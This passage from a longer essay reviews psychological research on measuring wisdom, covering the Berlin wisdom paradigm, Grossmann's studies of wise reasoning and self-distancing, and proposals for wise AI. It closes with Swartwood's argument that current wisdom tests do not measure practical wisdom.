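*Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) sets out the procedure. Participants first practice thinking aloud, saying everything that goes through their heads as they multiply 24 by 36, name 20 animals, and count the left and right turns they made on the way to the interview. If they stop talking for ten seconds, the interviewer asks them to continue. They then practice on problems with no correct answer, such as planning a special dinner for eight.

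The interviewer then presents the real problem. One of the best-known is very short: A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. What should one consider and do? Other problems are more detailed. In one, Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just finished a business degree and opened her own firm when she hears that her son has been left with two small children. She could give up the firm and live with him, or help him pay for child care. Participants may ask for more information. The interviewer will not supply it, but raters can later see from these requests what participants thought they needed to know.

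The Berlin group recruited raters through newspaper advertisements, looking for people who often give advice and have experience in evaluating texts. The raters are usually not psychologists, and they don't know who gave which answer or what the researchers expect to find.

The raters train for about a week. They begin by rating how well a bicycle, a sports car and other vehicles would carry heavy cargo over a long distance, then rate fairy tales. These exercises teach them to compare each item with an ideal instead of ranking the items against one another. They then split into groups of at least two, and each group learns one of the five criteria for a wise answer. They don't learn the other four until they have finished, so that an answer's strength on one criterion won't affect its score on the rest. Each group discusses what an ideal answer would contain and practices on sample transcripts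 until its scores match the researchers' scores.

The scale runs from 1, for an answer with very little resemblance to the ideal, to 7, for one that closely fits it.

| Criterion | What earns a 1 | What earns a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge about life | Discussing only the themes that the problem mentions | Covering many themes and exploring at least two in depth |
| Procedural knowledge about life | Discussing one course of action, with no way of comparing it with others | Working through at least two scenarios, matching means to goals, and considering whom to involve and how to advise them |
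| Life-span contextualism | Mentioning age or circumstances only in passing | Connecting the person's past, present and future with their age, relationships and historical period |
| Value relativism | Laying down a rule for everyone, or hardly looking beyond one's own position | Separating one's own values from other people's and showing how the best solution depends on theirs |
| Uncertainty | Assuming that the future is predictable | Expecting surprises and explaining how to decide anyway and revise the decision later |

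Two of the criteria, factual and procedural knowledge, apply to any expertise. A chess master, for example, knows many facts about the game and many procedures for choosing a move. The Berlin group considers the other three criteria specific to wisdom.

In the manual, "value relativism" means recognizing that sensible people have different priorities, so the name is misleading, because the manual rejects the idea that all values are equally good. For example, the manual describes it as dogmatic to say that suicide is something a family should not have to deal with. Saying that one should think about how a suicide would affect the surviving relatives shows the attitude the raters look for.

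A speaker who admits that plans may fail and makes good guesses about what is likely to happen gets only a 4 on uncertainty. To get a 7, the speaker also has to explain how to cope, perhaps by testing a plan before committing to it or having an alternative ready.

Baltes and Staudinger generally call an answer "wise" only if it scores above 5 on all five criteria. They report that scores on the different criteria have correlations of 0.50 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Adults who took the test again after 12 months got similar scores, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.94.

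The manual warns raters that a short text can be better than a long one, but it is hard to explore two themes in depth and work through two scenarios in a few sentences. Someone who saw the right answer immediately and stated it briefly would therefore probably score badly.

### A low-rated and a high-rated answer

In the low-rated answer about the 15-year-old girl, the speaker says that marrying at 15 would be utterly wrong and that one has to tell the girl so. When the interviewer asks for more, the speaker adds only that it would be irresponsible to support such a crazy idea.

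The high-rated speaker agrees that marriage is generally not good for 15-year-olds, but considers reasons this girl might be an exception. She might be terminally ill or have just lost her parents. She might live in another culture or period, or have grown up with different values. The speaker also thinks about how to talk with her and how she may be feeling.

In the published excerpt, the high-rated speaker never says whether the girl should marry, and the low-rated speaker may well be right that she shouldn't. Neither point should affect the ratings, because the manual tells trainers to make sure that raters judge the themes and reasons in an answer, whatever decision it recommends.

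The sample answers about Joyce show how little the speaker's decision affects the score. Both speakers recommend roughly that Joyce keep her business and help with money. In the low-rated answer, a model for scores of 1 or 2, the speaker says that Joyce should run her business, should by no means move in with her son, and could give him money if he needs it. The speaker needs no further information, because trying to consider everything "eventually drives you crazy." In the high-rated answer, a model for scores of 6 or 7, the speaker asks whether the son even wants his mother's help, whether her health will last, and what would happen to her employees. This speaker suggests that she try living with the family for a week or two before deciding, but eventually leans toward having her pay for a housekeeper and help choose one.

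The Berlin group avoids Jacobson's problem of how to check whether such decisions are good, because raters can check whether someone has thought about Joyce's employees without knowing what Joyce should do. This is why critics doubt that the tests measure wisdom itself. Swartwood thinks they capture at most some of its prerequisites, and the sociologist Monika Ardelt holds that wisdom is a quality of persons and not a body of knowledge.

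### Who scores well

Few people seem to come close to the Berlin standard for a wise answer. In two studies, clinical psychologists scored higher than other professionals of similar age and education, but they averaged only 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Baltes and Staudinger describe this as slightly above the scale's mean value, although the midpoint is 4. Some individual answers may have been excellent, but the typical psychologist was far from scoring above 5 on everything.

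Baltes and Staudinger combined four studies with 533 people aged 20 to 89 and found that average scores barely changed with age between about 25 and 75. Scores showed tentative signs of decline after that, which they attribute to the general weakening of mental abilities in very old age. Research with adolescents suggested that the main growth in this knowledge before adulthood happens between about 15 and 25.

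On the Berlin tests, a typical 30-year-old does about as well as a typical 70-year-old, which seems to count against Aristotle's view that the young lack the experience for practical wisdom. However, the tests compared people born decades apart, and if the older participants had less schooling, for example, that could have hidden a gain from experience. There was also some evidence that older people with the right kinds of experience were overrepresented in the top fifth of scores. Baltes and Staudinger predicted that the "world record" in wisdom might belong to someone in their sixties.

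How wisdom changes with age also depends on how psychologists measure it. According to a review reported by the news site PsyPost, scores on tests like the Berlin ones rise in young adulthood and then level off or decline, while scores on some other measures rise steadily with age or follow a U-shaped curve.

To find out what does predict a high score, Staudinger, David Lopez and Baltes gave people 14 tests of intelligence, personality, creativity and thinking style, which yielded 33 measures. Ten of these helped predict Berlin scores and together accounted for 40 percent of the variance in scores between people. No single measure accounted for more than 18 percent.

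Intelligence and personality each explained only 2 percent of the variation in scores beyond what the other kinds of measure explained. Creativity and thinking style explained 15 percent. People did better if they liked to evaluate and compare issues, or if they liked to go beyond existing rules and could tolerate ambiguity. Part of this link is probably built into the test, since someone who tolerates ambiguity will find it easier to talk about uncertainty in the way raters reward.

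After the researchers controlled for all 33 measures, a person's score on other Berlin problems explained a further 19 percent of the variance. Baltes and Staudinger conclude that the tests measure something more than intelligence and personality. That seems right, but some of it may be a talent for discussing other people's troubles aloud while being recorded, which every Berlin problem of this kind requires.

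Later work also links wisdom to openness to experience, the trait of being curious and willing to consider new ideas. In *Wisdom and Psychosocial Functioning in Later Life*, a study of 163 people aged 68 to 77, those with higher Berlin scores tended to be more open and more interested in psychological explanations. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier combined the results of many studies that measured wisdom in different ways. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they call the link with openness one of the most consistent findings in the field. They also report that wisdom is more closely related to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

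### Whether a profession can train wisdom

The Berlin group studied clinical psychologists because their training and daily work deal with the kinds of problems in the test. *Occupational settings facilitating wisdom-related knowledge* (Smith, Staudinger and Baltes, 1994) compared 24 female clinicians, 12 aged 26 to 37 and 12 aged 65 to 82, with women in other professions and found that the clinicians did better.

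Clinical psychologists might have done better even before they entered the profession, since it may attract people who are good at thinking about life's problems. Staudinger, Maciel, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *What predicts wisdom-related performance?*, therefore also measured intelligence and personality in 36 female clinical psychologists and 54 highly educated women from other fields. Profession was the largest separate predictor, accounting by itself for 15 percent of the variance in scores.

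This makes it more likely that the profession teaches something, but doesn't prove it. The researchers could adjust only for the traits they measured, and people might choose clinical work because of an interest in others that the tests missed. To separate training from selection, the researchers would have had to test people before and after training and compare them with similar people who trained for something else.

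It is also unclear how much the lesson helps outside the interview, given the evidence that experienced psychotherapists don't reliably get better results than novices. Clinicians may learn to discuss a problem from many sides without getting better at solving it. If years of professional work on life problems produce an average score of 3.8, no profession should expect experience alone to make its members wise.

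A more skeptical explanation is that the clinicians did well because psychologists wrote the test. Clinicians learn to ask about family background, withhold judgment and explore a client's feelings, all of which earn points under the criteria. A judge or a farmer might reach an equally good decision but explain it in a way that earns fewer points. Lay raters don't remove this problem, because they apply the psychologists' definitions.

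Baltes, Staudinger, Maercker and colleagues (1995), in *People nominated as wise*, tested this explanation. A panel of non-psychologists who didn't know the Berlin definition chose 21 people they regarded as wise from 156 public figures. None was a psychologist, and their ages ranged from 41 to 79, with an average of 64. The researchers compared them with clinical psychologists of the same age range and with two groups of college graduates who worked outside the human services, one aged 25 to 35 and the other 60 to 80.

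Everyone answered two problems, one about planning a life and one in which a good friend calls to say that he or she has decided to commit suicide. Overall, the nominees did at least as well as the clinicians. They scored higher than any other group on the suicide problem, and they excelled on value relativism.

The result shows that people can do well on the test without training in psychology. It also gives some reason to think the test measures part of what people ordinarily mean by wisdom, because the panel chose the nominees without using the Berlin criteria. But it doesn't show that the test is free of bias. If the criteria gave clinicians an unfair advantage, the nominees could have been wiser than the clinicians and still scored the same. The nominees were also prominent people, who are probably more used than most to speaking at length about difficult subjects. A better check would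 be to test people who are known locally for their wisdom but seldom speak in public.

### Talking the problem over first

In all these studies, people answered alone, but they rarely make important decisions that way. In *Interactive Minds*, Staudinger and Baltes (1996) tested whether consulting others would help. Some participants discussed the problem with someone close to them, such as a partner or friend, before each answered individually. Others imagined discussing it with a person of their choice, and a third group had time to think alone. The researchers compared these groups with people who answered in the usual way.

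Discussion raised scores if people then had time to reflect on what they had heard. The gain was close to one standard deviation, enough to lift an average person above roughly 80 percent of those who answered without such help, if scores follow a bell curve. Older adults gained more than younger ones from a real conversation. Baltes and Staudinger take this as a sign that, over the years, people acquire knowledge that others can help them use.

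Imagined conversations also raised scores, even though an imaginary partner can't supply new facts. The participants must already have known things they would not have mentioned if they had answered immediately. Perhaps picturing how a thoughtful aunt would respond reminds people to ask about the girl's parents or Joyce's health.

We can therefore infer less about a person from one score than it may seem, since the same person could do much better after a conversation and a walk. This is encouraging for anyone who needs advice, because an adviser of ordinary ability who consults others and then thinks it over might give a better answer than a more gifted one who replies immediately. However, the experiment measured only how highly the Berlin raters scored the answers, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked out better.

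### How the tasks changed

Most of the problems in the 1994 manual, like Joyce's, describe a named character who is considering two options. Berlin researchers also came to use less detailed problems, such as the telephone call from the suicidal friend, or the question of what people should do when they realize that they have not achieved what they once planned. These problems don't present options, so participants have to work out for themselves what there is to decide.

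Baltes and Alexandra Freund tried a very different task, in which people read about a problem and chose between two proverbs, one of which matched a strategy that the Berlin group associates with successful development. For example, someone whose usual methods have failed might choose between "when there is no wind, grab the oars" and "everything comes to he who waits." People chose the matching proverb more often than the other, and older adults chose as quickly as younger ones, although they are usually much slower on tests of reaction time. This task doesn't reward long answers, but recognizing good advice is much easier than thinking of it. The task also treats waiting as the wrong answer, although waiting is sometimes wise.

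None of these tasks asks people about their own lives. The manual says that the researchers want general knowledge about life, whether or not people apply it to themselves. In 2000, Baltes and Staudinger acknowledged that they did not know whether people who excel on the tests also manage their own lives better.

In 2008, Staudinger and Charlotte Mickler published a test of what they called personal wisdom. Participants still think aloud and trained raters still score their answers, but participants talk about what they are like as a friend, including their strengths and weaknesses. The raters use five new criteria, such as self-knowledge and the ability to see oneself from a distance. Someone who can calmly give advice about the marriage of a stranger's daughter may find it much harder to talk about themselves in this way.

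## Research on wise reasoning

The psychologist Igor Grossmann uses the biblical king Solomon as an example of someone who was neither simply wise nor simply unwise. People traveled far to hear Solomon's advice, but his bad decisions about his own life helped to ruin his kingdom. While the Berlin group treated wisdom as knowledge that a person has, Grossmann studies wise reasoning, which a person may do in one situation and not in the next.

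Grossmann (2017), in *Wisdom in Context*, drew its components from earlier theories of wisdom and adult development:

- Intellectual humility is recognizing the limits of what one knows, for example by checking whether one's first opinion of a quarrel might be wrong.
- Recognition of uncertainty and change is seeing that a situation could develop in several ways.
- Attention to other viewpoints is making an effort to see the matter as the other people involved see it.
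- Search for a compromise is trying to reconcile the interests at stake.

Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, illustrate wise reasoning with a letter to an advice columnist. A woman's husband keeps showing political clips to their guests, who are too polite to object, and he refuses to stop. A wise reasoner might admit to not knowing why he does it, remember that he may lose interest after the election, and look for an arrangement that suits him and the guests. A clever but self-centered person might list every time he has done it, which would probably make him defensive. Grossmann and Brienza don't say what the woman should do, because they think wise reasoning can lead to more than one solution.

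These components resemble three of the five Berlin criteria. Grossmann leaves out the other two, factual and procedural knowledge about life, so a person can reason wisely in this sense about a subject they know little about. For example, Helen, the imagined ethics committee chair, would probably score well even if she had only just heard of pretraining.

### Age and social conflicts

In *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), Grossmann and five colleagues asked a representative community sample to read about conflicts and predict how they would unfold. Some conflicts were between groups, such as ethnic tension in an unfamiliar country, and others were between individuals. In one letter that Grossmann's group has used, a woman orders a headstone for her parents without consulting her brothers, then expects them to pay their share. An interviewer asks what will happen,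 why, and what people should do, and raters look for the components of wise reasoning in the answers.

Older people reasoned more wisely than young and middle-aged people, although they did worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers suggested giving older people key roles in legal decisions, counseling and negotiations between groups.

This fits Aristotle's view of the old better than the Berlin results do, but later studies make the recommendation look premature. When Grossmann's group compared Americans with Japanese people, older Americans again scored higher than younger ones, but *Does Wisdom Really Come with Age?* (Association for Psychological Science) reports no link with age among the Japanese. Young Japanese people reasoned more wisely about conflicts between individuals than young Americans did. Grossmann suggests this is because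 young Japanese people, like older Americans, think of themselves less as separate individuals. If so, the older Americans may have done better because of when they grew up, and today's young Americans won't necessarily catch up as they age.

### Other people's problems and one's own

*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) tested whether most people share Solomon's weakness. In the first of three experiments, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined either that their own partner had cheated on them or that their best friend's partner had cheated on the friend. They rated how important it was to get more information and look for a compromise, and how much they had considered other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the relationship might develop. Students who thought about a friend's relationship scored more than one standard deviation higher than those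 who thought about their own.

The second experiment, with 120 students, tested a remedy called self-distancing. Some students thought about the problem using "I" and "me". Others used a name and "he" or "she", so a student called Chris would ask why Chris felt this way. Students who thought about their own problem in the third person reasoned more wisely than those who did so in the first person, and about as wisely as those who thought about a friend's problem.

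In the third experiment, 267 adults aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80 imagined a betrayal of trust. Self-distancing helped again, but it accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 6 percent in the second experiment. Older people did no better than younger ones, whether the problem was their own or that of someone close to them.

The paper's subtitle says that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap between the two kinds of problem, which is more than the data show. Combining the second and third experiments, Grossmann and Kross estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.98 to 1.28). The gap could therefore be zero or as large as in the first experiment.

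One of the questions about humility, which asked people how certain they were of their answers, was also a problem. In the third experiment, the replies had little or no positive relation to the rest of the wisdom score, so the researchers dropped the question. They measured humility by how much people wanted to know about the context, but someone can want more information and still be sure they are right.

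Other researchers have also found that people reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own, though the gap is usually smaller than in the first experiment. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* combines 20 results from six studies and gives an average gap of 0.317 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person thinking about someone else's problem would do better than about 62 percent of people thinking about their own. There were too few studies to check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

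Not everyone shows the gap. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* describes a study in which people strongly committed to pursuing virtue endorsed wise strategies equally for their own and other people's problems. This fits Aristotle's view that practical wisdom requires good character. But people who want to be virtuous may also be more likely to say they would consider everyone's point of view, whether or not they would.

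Grossmann and Kross suggest that organizations choosing advisers on social dilemmas consider whether an adviser's own interests are involved. A parliamentary committee could follow this advice by excluding people who own shares in AI companies. But everyone has a stake in how AI turns out, so the committee's advisers would have to imagine some distance from the issue.

In a similar 2012 study described by Grossmann and Brienza, Kross and Grossmann recruited people with polarized political views and asked them to think about a candidate they opposed becoming president of the United States. Half took the perspective of an American living in the United States, and half that of an Icelander living in Iceland. Those who took the Icelander's perspective were humbler about what they knew, saw more ways that things could change, and were more willing to discuss politics with people from both parties.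 In a related study, people who thought about their careers during the 2008 recession also reasoned more wisely when they took a distanced perspective. Grossmann and Brienza call the effect of distance reliable but not large.

The election study is the closest of these experiments to the question about AI, because it involved a whole country's future. An American official could similarly imagine how a proposed AI law would look to someone in Kenya. This might make the official less dogmatic, but the experiment doesn't show that it would make their predictions more accurate.

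### Practicing a distanced view

In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can make a habit of self-distancing. In their first experiment, 149 people in Canada kept an online diary for four weeks. On days when they had a notable social experience, such as an argument, they wrote about it. The researchers randomly assigned some to write in the third person and the others in the first. Before and after the four weeks, everyone wrote about a recent conflict of their own, and raters who didn't know who was in which group checked the texts for the four components and for attempts to resolve the conflict. They scored each theme from 1, if the writer didn't mention it, to 5, if the writer raised it several times and explored it in depth at least twice.

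Only the people who had written in the third person improved, but at the end of the month the two groups did not differ statistically significantly. The third-person group seems to have started slightly behind, so some of its gain was catching up.

The second, larger experiment produced a clearer result. It lasted a week and involved 406 American and Canadian online workers, including a third group who could use any pronouns they liked. All three groups improved, but the third-person group improved most and finished ahead of the other two. Its lead was small, since group differences accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in final scores.

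About six diary entries affected how people wrote about a new conflict, which is still encouraging. The training also didn't require anyone to find out whether their decisions had been right, which is the feedback that Jacobson thinks is missing. But without that feedback, the research couldn't show that people made better decisions. In the first experiment, the third-person group reported a month later that they felt warmer toward people close to them during conflicts, which is some evidence of a wider benefit.

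### The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale

Asking people how wise they are takes less time than scoring texts by hand, but people tend to give flattering answers. This makes humility hard to measure this way, because people who claim to be exceptionally humble probably lack humility.

In 2018, Justin Brienza, Grossmann and others published the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*. The scale has people recall a particular event in detail and then report how they thought about it. This is easier than judging whether one is open-minded in general. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* gives two of the 21 items, "Thought about the things both parties might have in common" and "Thought the situation could unfold in many different ways." People answer from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

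The scale's internal consistency is about 0.9 out of 1, so people who report using one wise strategy tend to report using the others. Consistent answers don't show that the scale measures wisdom, and people can misremember or overstate how wisely they reasoned.

Researchers used the scale to study political conflict during the 2015 protests in Baltimore over police violence against Black Americans. Among people who identified strongly with either the protesters or the police, those who scored low on wise reasoning had extremely unfavorable views of the other side. Those who scored high had more balanced views of both, and they weren't apathetic, since they were more likely to want society to use the events as a reason for change. This doesn't show that wise reasoning made people less hostile, because someone who already disliked the other side less would also find it easier to think about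 what both sides had in common.

Brienza and Grossmann also found that people with more education and income reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others. A second study, which scored people's spoken or written reflections rather than a questionnaire, found the same for education. Most of the people who run AI companies and write AI laws are highly educated and have high incomes. Their status is not evidence that they reason wisely, though they may reason better about policy than about personal conflicts.

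### How much one person varies

If wise reasoning depends so much on the situation, it may not make sense to call anyone wise. *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges*, by Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, investigated this by asking people to record in a diary each day's most significant challenge and how they had thought about it. Over nine days, a person's scores varied from day to day at least as much as average scores varied between people. Scores on any two days had a correlation of only about 0.20. People showed more humility about problems that involved others than about problems that didn't.

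Even people with a reputation for wisdom think more wisely on some occasions than on others. Researchers in the Austrian province of Carinthia used newspapers and radio to ask the public to nominate wise people, then interviewed the nominees on different days about difficult experiences. Within an interview, nominees who did well on one aspect of wise thinking usually did well on the others, with a correlation of 0.70, but the correlation between interviews was 0.30. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* points out that people who score low on tests of wisdom can also remember occasions when they did something wise.

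These low correlations don't mean that there are no lasting differences between people. Extraverts also have quiet days, and psychologists identify them by their average. When Grossmann and colleagues compared each person's average on odd days with their average on even days, the correlation rose to 0.48. A standard formula predicts roughly this. If single days correlate at 0.20, the average of *k* days should correlate with the average of another *k* days at

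0.20*k* / (1 + 0.20(*k* − 1))

| Days in each average | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.69 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers advise testing someone on at least nine occasions before estimating how wise they generally are. By this formula, even nine occasions leave a good deal of doubt, and ranking people with much confidence would take 36. An interview panel that asks a candidate about one hard decision learns very little about how wisely the candidate usually reasons.

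"Wise" can therefore still describe a person, if it means they reason wisely more often than most people. This meaning is weaker than Swartwood's definition of an expert, which requires a reliably superior grasp of what to do. However, the diary measured how often people used certain strategies, and not every problem calls for all of them. Someone who sees a stranger hitting a child doesn't need to look for a compromise, so some of the variation may come from people responding sensibly to different situations.

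These results give anyone seeking advice a reason to consider the conditions in which an adviser works. A committee might get better advice from a fairly wise person with no money at stake than from a wiser one defending their own past decisions.

### The common wisdom model

Like the five abilities on Swartwood's list, the components of wise reasoning can serve a bad purpose, since a skilled swindler also sees things from the victim's point of view. In 2020, an international team led by Grossmann reviewed the main psychological theories of wisdom and proposed a "common wisdom model" that also includes good aims. According to the University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, these aims are to consider our shared humanity, focus on the common good and pursue the truth. The other half is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which includes being humble about what one knows,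 adapting to the context, and considering and balancing different viewpoints. Combining good aims with these skills is close to Aristotle's view that practical wisdom is cleverness with good goals.

Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, welcome the attempt to model wisdom but think the model is vague about its two halves, good aims and examining one's own thinking, and doesn't explain how they are related. In some passages, good aims seem to lead people to examine their thinking, while in others, examining their thinking seems to let people overcome self-interest. Anyone who wants to teach wisdom needs to know which half leads to the other, or whether they have to teach both separately.

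Lees and Young's main complaint is that the model's definition of metacognition excludes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They discuss an example in which someone has to deliver the rings to a wedding but can only get a train ticket by stealing one from a distracted and apparently wealthy traveler. According to the model, an unwise person would simply apply the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser person would also consider loyalty to the couple. Lees and Young reply that considering both needn't involve thinking about one's own thinking, any more than weighing taste against health in a fast-food restaurant does. To notice that loyalty matters, the person would most likely imagine how the couple would feel, which is theory of mind.

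This dispute has practical consequences, because a person can consider someone's viewpoint and get it completely wrong. An American official might think hard about how the Chinese government would see a pause in AI development and still misjudge its view. The official would earn credit for considering other viewpoints, but the resulting policy could be a disaster. Lees and Young knew of no research that had directly tested whether people who score well on wisdom judge others' thoughts more accurately.

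Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, responded by clarifying what they meant by morality and expanding on how it relates to metacognition. They argue that researchers need a shared language to build on each other's results. But researchers have not settled on one model. Judith Glück and Weststrate have since proposed another, in which a person's emotions and concern for others help determine whether they can use what they know in a difficult situation.

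### Problems that defeat analysis

Most of this research is about quarrels and betrayals. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), including Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, give a more general account of what wisdom is for. They argue that people need wisdom for "intractable" problems, which ordinary analysis can't solve because they are too novel, uncertain or complicated, or because they involve values that nobody can put on one scale. They list seven features that can make a problem intractable, and the question of AI's future arguably has all of them.

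| Feature | What it means | Example from AI's future |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values in conflict have no common scale | Comparing safety with liberty |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what people want | People who stop caring about privacy once AI has removed it |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list every outcome or give each a well-founded probability | The kinds of society that could exist alongside superintelligence |
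| Chaotic | Small differences at the start can have large, unpredictable effects | One theft of model weights that changes which country leads |
| Non-stationary | The process itself keeps changing | AI that speeds up AI research and breaks past trends |
| Out-of-distribution | The situation is far outside anyone's experience | Machines that surpass people at most intellectual work |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing | Working out how every company and government would respond to every possible law |

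The case is strongest for the first two features and for the question being outside anyone's experience. Radical uncertainty is more controversial, because forecasters give probabilities for AI's effects and would deny that the numbers are arbitrary. Some parts of the question, such as how secure a model's weights are today, have none of these features.

Johnson and colleagues describe two kinds of strategy for intractable problems. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself, using rules of thumb and stories about what might cause what, like those people tell in a premortem. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by finding the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and rejecting results that make no sense. For example, a leading cardiologist might follow either "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts". She shows wisdom by deferring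 to a junior colleague when she realizes the colleague knows more about this patient's history.

Many rules of thumb are useful because people have tried them for generations. Families, for example, have had many chances to learn that a quarrel over money can estrange siblings. Nobody has had a chance to test rules for managing the arrival of superintelligence, so people borrow rules from elsewhere, and these give conflicting advice. Following the rule "avoid the worst-case scenario", someone who fears extinction would stop building AI, while someone who fears a permanent dictatorship would try not to let a dictator build it first. Johnson and colleagues are right that people then need a good way to choose between strategies. The cardiologist can choose by asking who knows the patient best, but there is no equally simple way to choose a strategy for superintelligence.

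### Tests of language models

Johnson and colleagues also argue that AI systems themselves should be wise. They think a system aware of the limits of its knowledge would be safer, easier to understand and better at cooperating. They propose training AI to use wise strategies instead of giving it the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. When they last revised the paper, in May 2025, they thought language models were poor at metacognition and often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones.

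One proposal for measuring progress is to give models new, detailed versions of the dilemmas psychologists use with people, and have human raters score the reasoning. The versions have to be new because models may have been trained on the published ones. The proposal also calls for some dilemmas about the model's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

Two studies from 2026 each examine one component of wise reasoning. *Accurate but Not Humble* evaluates the humility of AI agents that face conflicting information. As the title suggests, an agent can answer correctly without being suitably humble about its answer.

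In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models write compromises and asked 50 people how acceptable some of them were. The best method repeatedly measured the empathic similarity between a draft compromise and each side's viewpoint, and gave the model the result as feedback. This worked better than having the model reason step by step. The researchers then used the compromises to train two smaller models, which could write good compromises without the feedback.

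A compromise that both sides accept is useful, but it can still be unwise if it ignores people who weren't consulted. For example, an AI company and a government might agree on a rule that leaves all the risk with the public.

High scores on a full test of wise reasoning would also be harder to interpret for a model than for a person. A person who has just imagined a betrayal usually has to overcome some anger to write about the other person's point of view. A language model can discuss every theme on the raters' list in depth for any conflict. Researchers would have to watch the model act to find out whether its humility affects what it does, for example by checking whether it asks before taking a step it can't undo.

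## Whether these tests measure practical wisdom

Anyone who uses a wisdom test to choose an adviser assumes that people who score well also decide well. In *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* (2020), Swartwood argues that we have no good reason to assume this. To find out whether a test measures expertise in a field, researchers need a clear account of success in that field, which they have for chess but not for decisions about how to live.

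### Chess, teaching and Mess

The Elo scale rates chess players by their tournament results, so researchers can check other tests of chess skill against those ratings. Chess masters remember regular positions better than other people, but Swartwood reports that scores on recall tasks correlate at best weakly with how well people play. Early research also found that experts don't think further ahead than novices.

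The "best move" task asks players to choose a move in a given position. Researchers compare each choice with the best move, which they work out by studying the games of players whose results show they are experts. They know this is a better test than the memory task because its scores correlate much more strongly with national and international rankings, which are also based on game results.

Teaching is harder, because people disagree about its goal. Some teachers are good at getting pupils through standardized tests and others at teaching habits such as perseverance. But researchers who settle on test results as the goal can find out which measures predict them. The Measures of Effective Teaching study combined background data, such as pupils' earlier results, with observations of videotaped lessons and pupils' evaluations. It followed more than 3,000 American teachers and assigned pupils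 to them at random, so that no teacher could look good just by getting the best class. The combined measure accurately predicted the pupils' achievement.

In the same study, trained raters watched videos of lessons and scored teachers on "best practices", such as engaging pupils, managing time well and giving good feedback. Those scores alone did not predict pupils' gains the way the combined measure did. James Stigler and Kevin Miller, whom Swartwood quotes, think this is because teaching depends so much on context. A critical remark may be what one pupil needs to think more deeply about a problem, but it may crush another. This is a bad sign for the Berlin tests, whose trained raters also check for features that good answers generally have.

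Swartwood then imagines a game called Mess, which uses the board and pieces of chess but has no checkmate. Players win by making moves that fit together into a coherent and beautiful strategy. They agree that some strategies are better than others but disagree widely about which. Because nobody can tell who has won, there is no way to check whether years of experience or memory for positions identifies Mess experts.

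Swartwood thinks decisions about how to live are like Mess in this respect. In one of his examples, a teacher named Maryam suspects that her friend's three-year-old son is autistic. Early help could do the boy a lot of good, but the friend distrusts psychologists and has made clear that she doesn't want Maryam's opinion. Some ways of handling this are surely better than others, but no simple rule identifies the better ones, and a maxim such as "do what is best for society" gives Maryam hardly any guidance.

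The argument has four premises:

1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement, or a component of one, only if the test is tied to clear and representative success conditions.
2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. Success in practical wisdom is grasping what one ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations.
4. Current wisdom tests are not tied to clear and representative success conditions for such decisions.

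So we can't be confident that current tests measure practical wisdom or its components. Elsewhere in the article, Swartwood says flatly that they don't measure it, but the argument doesn't prove this. For example, a test of Mess might happen to pick out the best players without anyone knowing that it does.

The second premise requires only that wise people decide reliably better than others. It doesn't depend on Swartwood's earlier claim that wisdom is an expert skill, so Stichter, who rejects that claim, could accept this argument.

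### Components and prerequisites

A defender of the tests could reply that they at least measure parts of wisdom, such as compassion or humility. Swartwood answers by distinguishing the components of an expertise from its prerequisites. A component is something experts have and novices tend to lack. Being conscious and knowing the rules are only prerequisites for playing chess well, because novices meet them too. Recognizing patterns quickly may be a component, but a test of it would have to pick out the patterns that help a player win, because some novices recognize patterns quickly and still lose.

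He thinks the Berlin tests measure prerequisites for practical wisdom. He points out that a clever undergraduate who had worked hard in a cultural anthropology class could have given the high-rated answer about the 15-year-old girl who wants to marry. The answer would show that the student knows some of what matters in such a situation, but not that the student can tell how to balance it all. Describing the girl's situation in more detail wouldn't help, because the five Berlin criteria don't distinguish better decisions from worse ones.

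The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, which Monika Ardelt published in 2003, asks people how far they agree with 39 statements about themselves and the world. The three dimensions are cognitive (wanting to understand life deeply), reflective (looking at things, including oneself, from several perspectives) and compassionate. The statements include "Ignorance is bliss" and one about trying to imagine being in someone's place before criticizing them.

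Two people could respond to all 39 statements identically and still give Maryam opposite advice. A wise person is compassionate, but so is a doctor who unwisely hides a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient anguish. Perseverance is no better a sign of wisdom, since a dedicated white nationalist may have plenty of it. Swartwood would count compassion as a component of wisdom only if it included knowing when, how and why to act on concern for others. A test of that knowledge would have to distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

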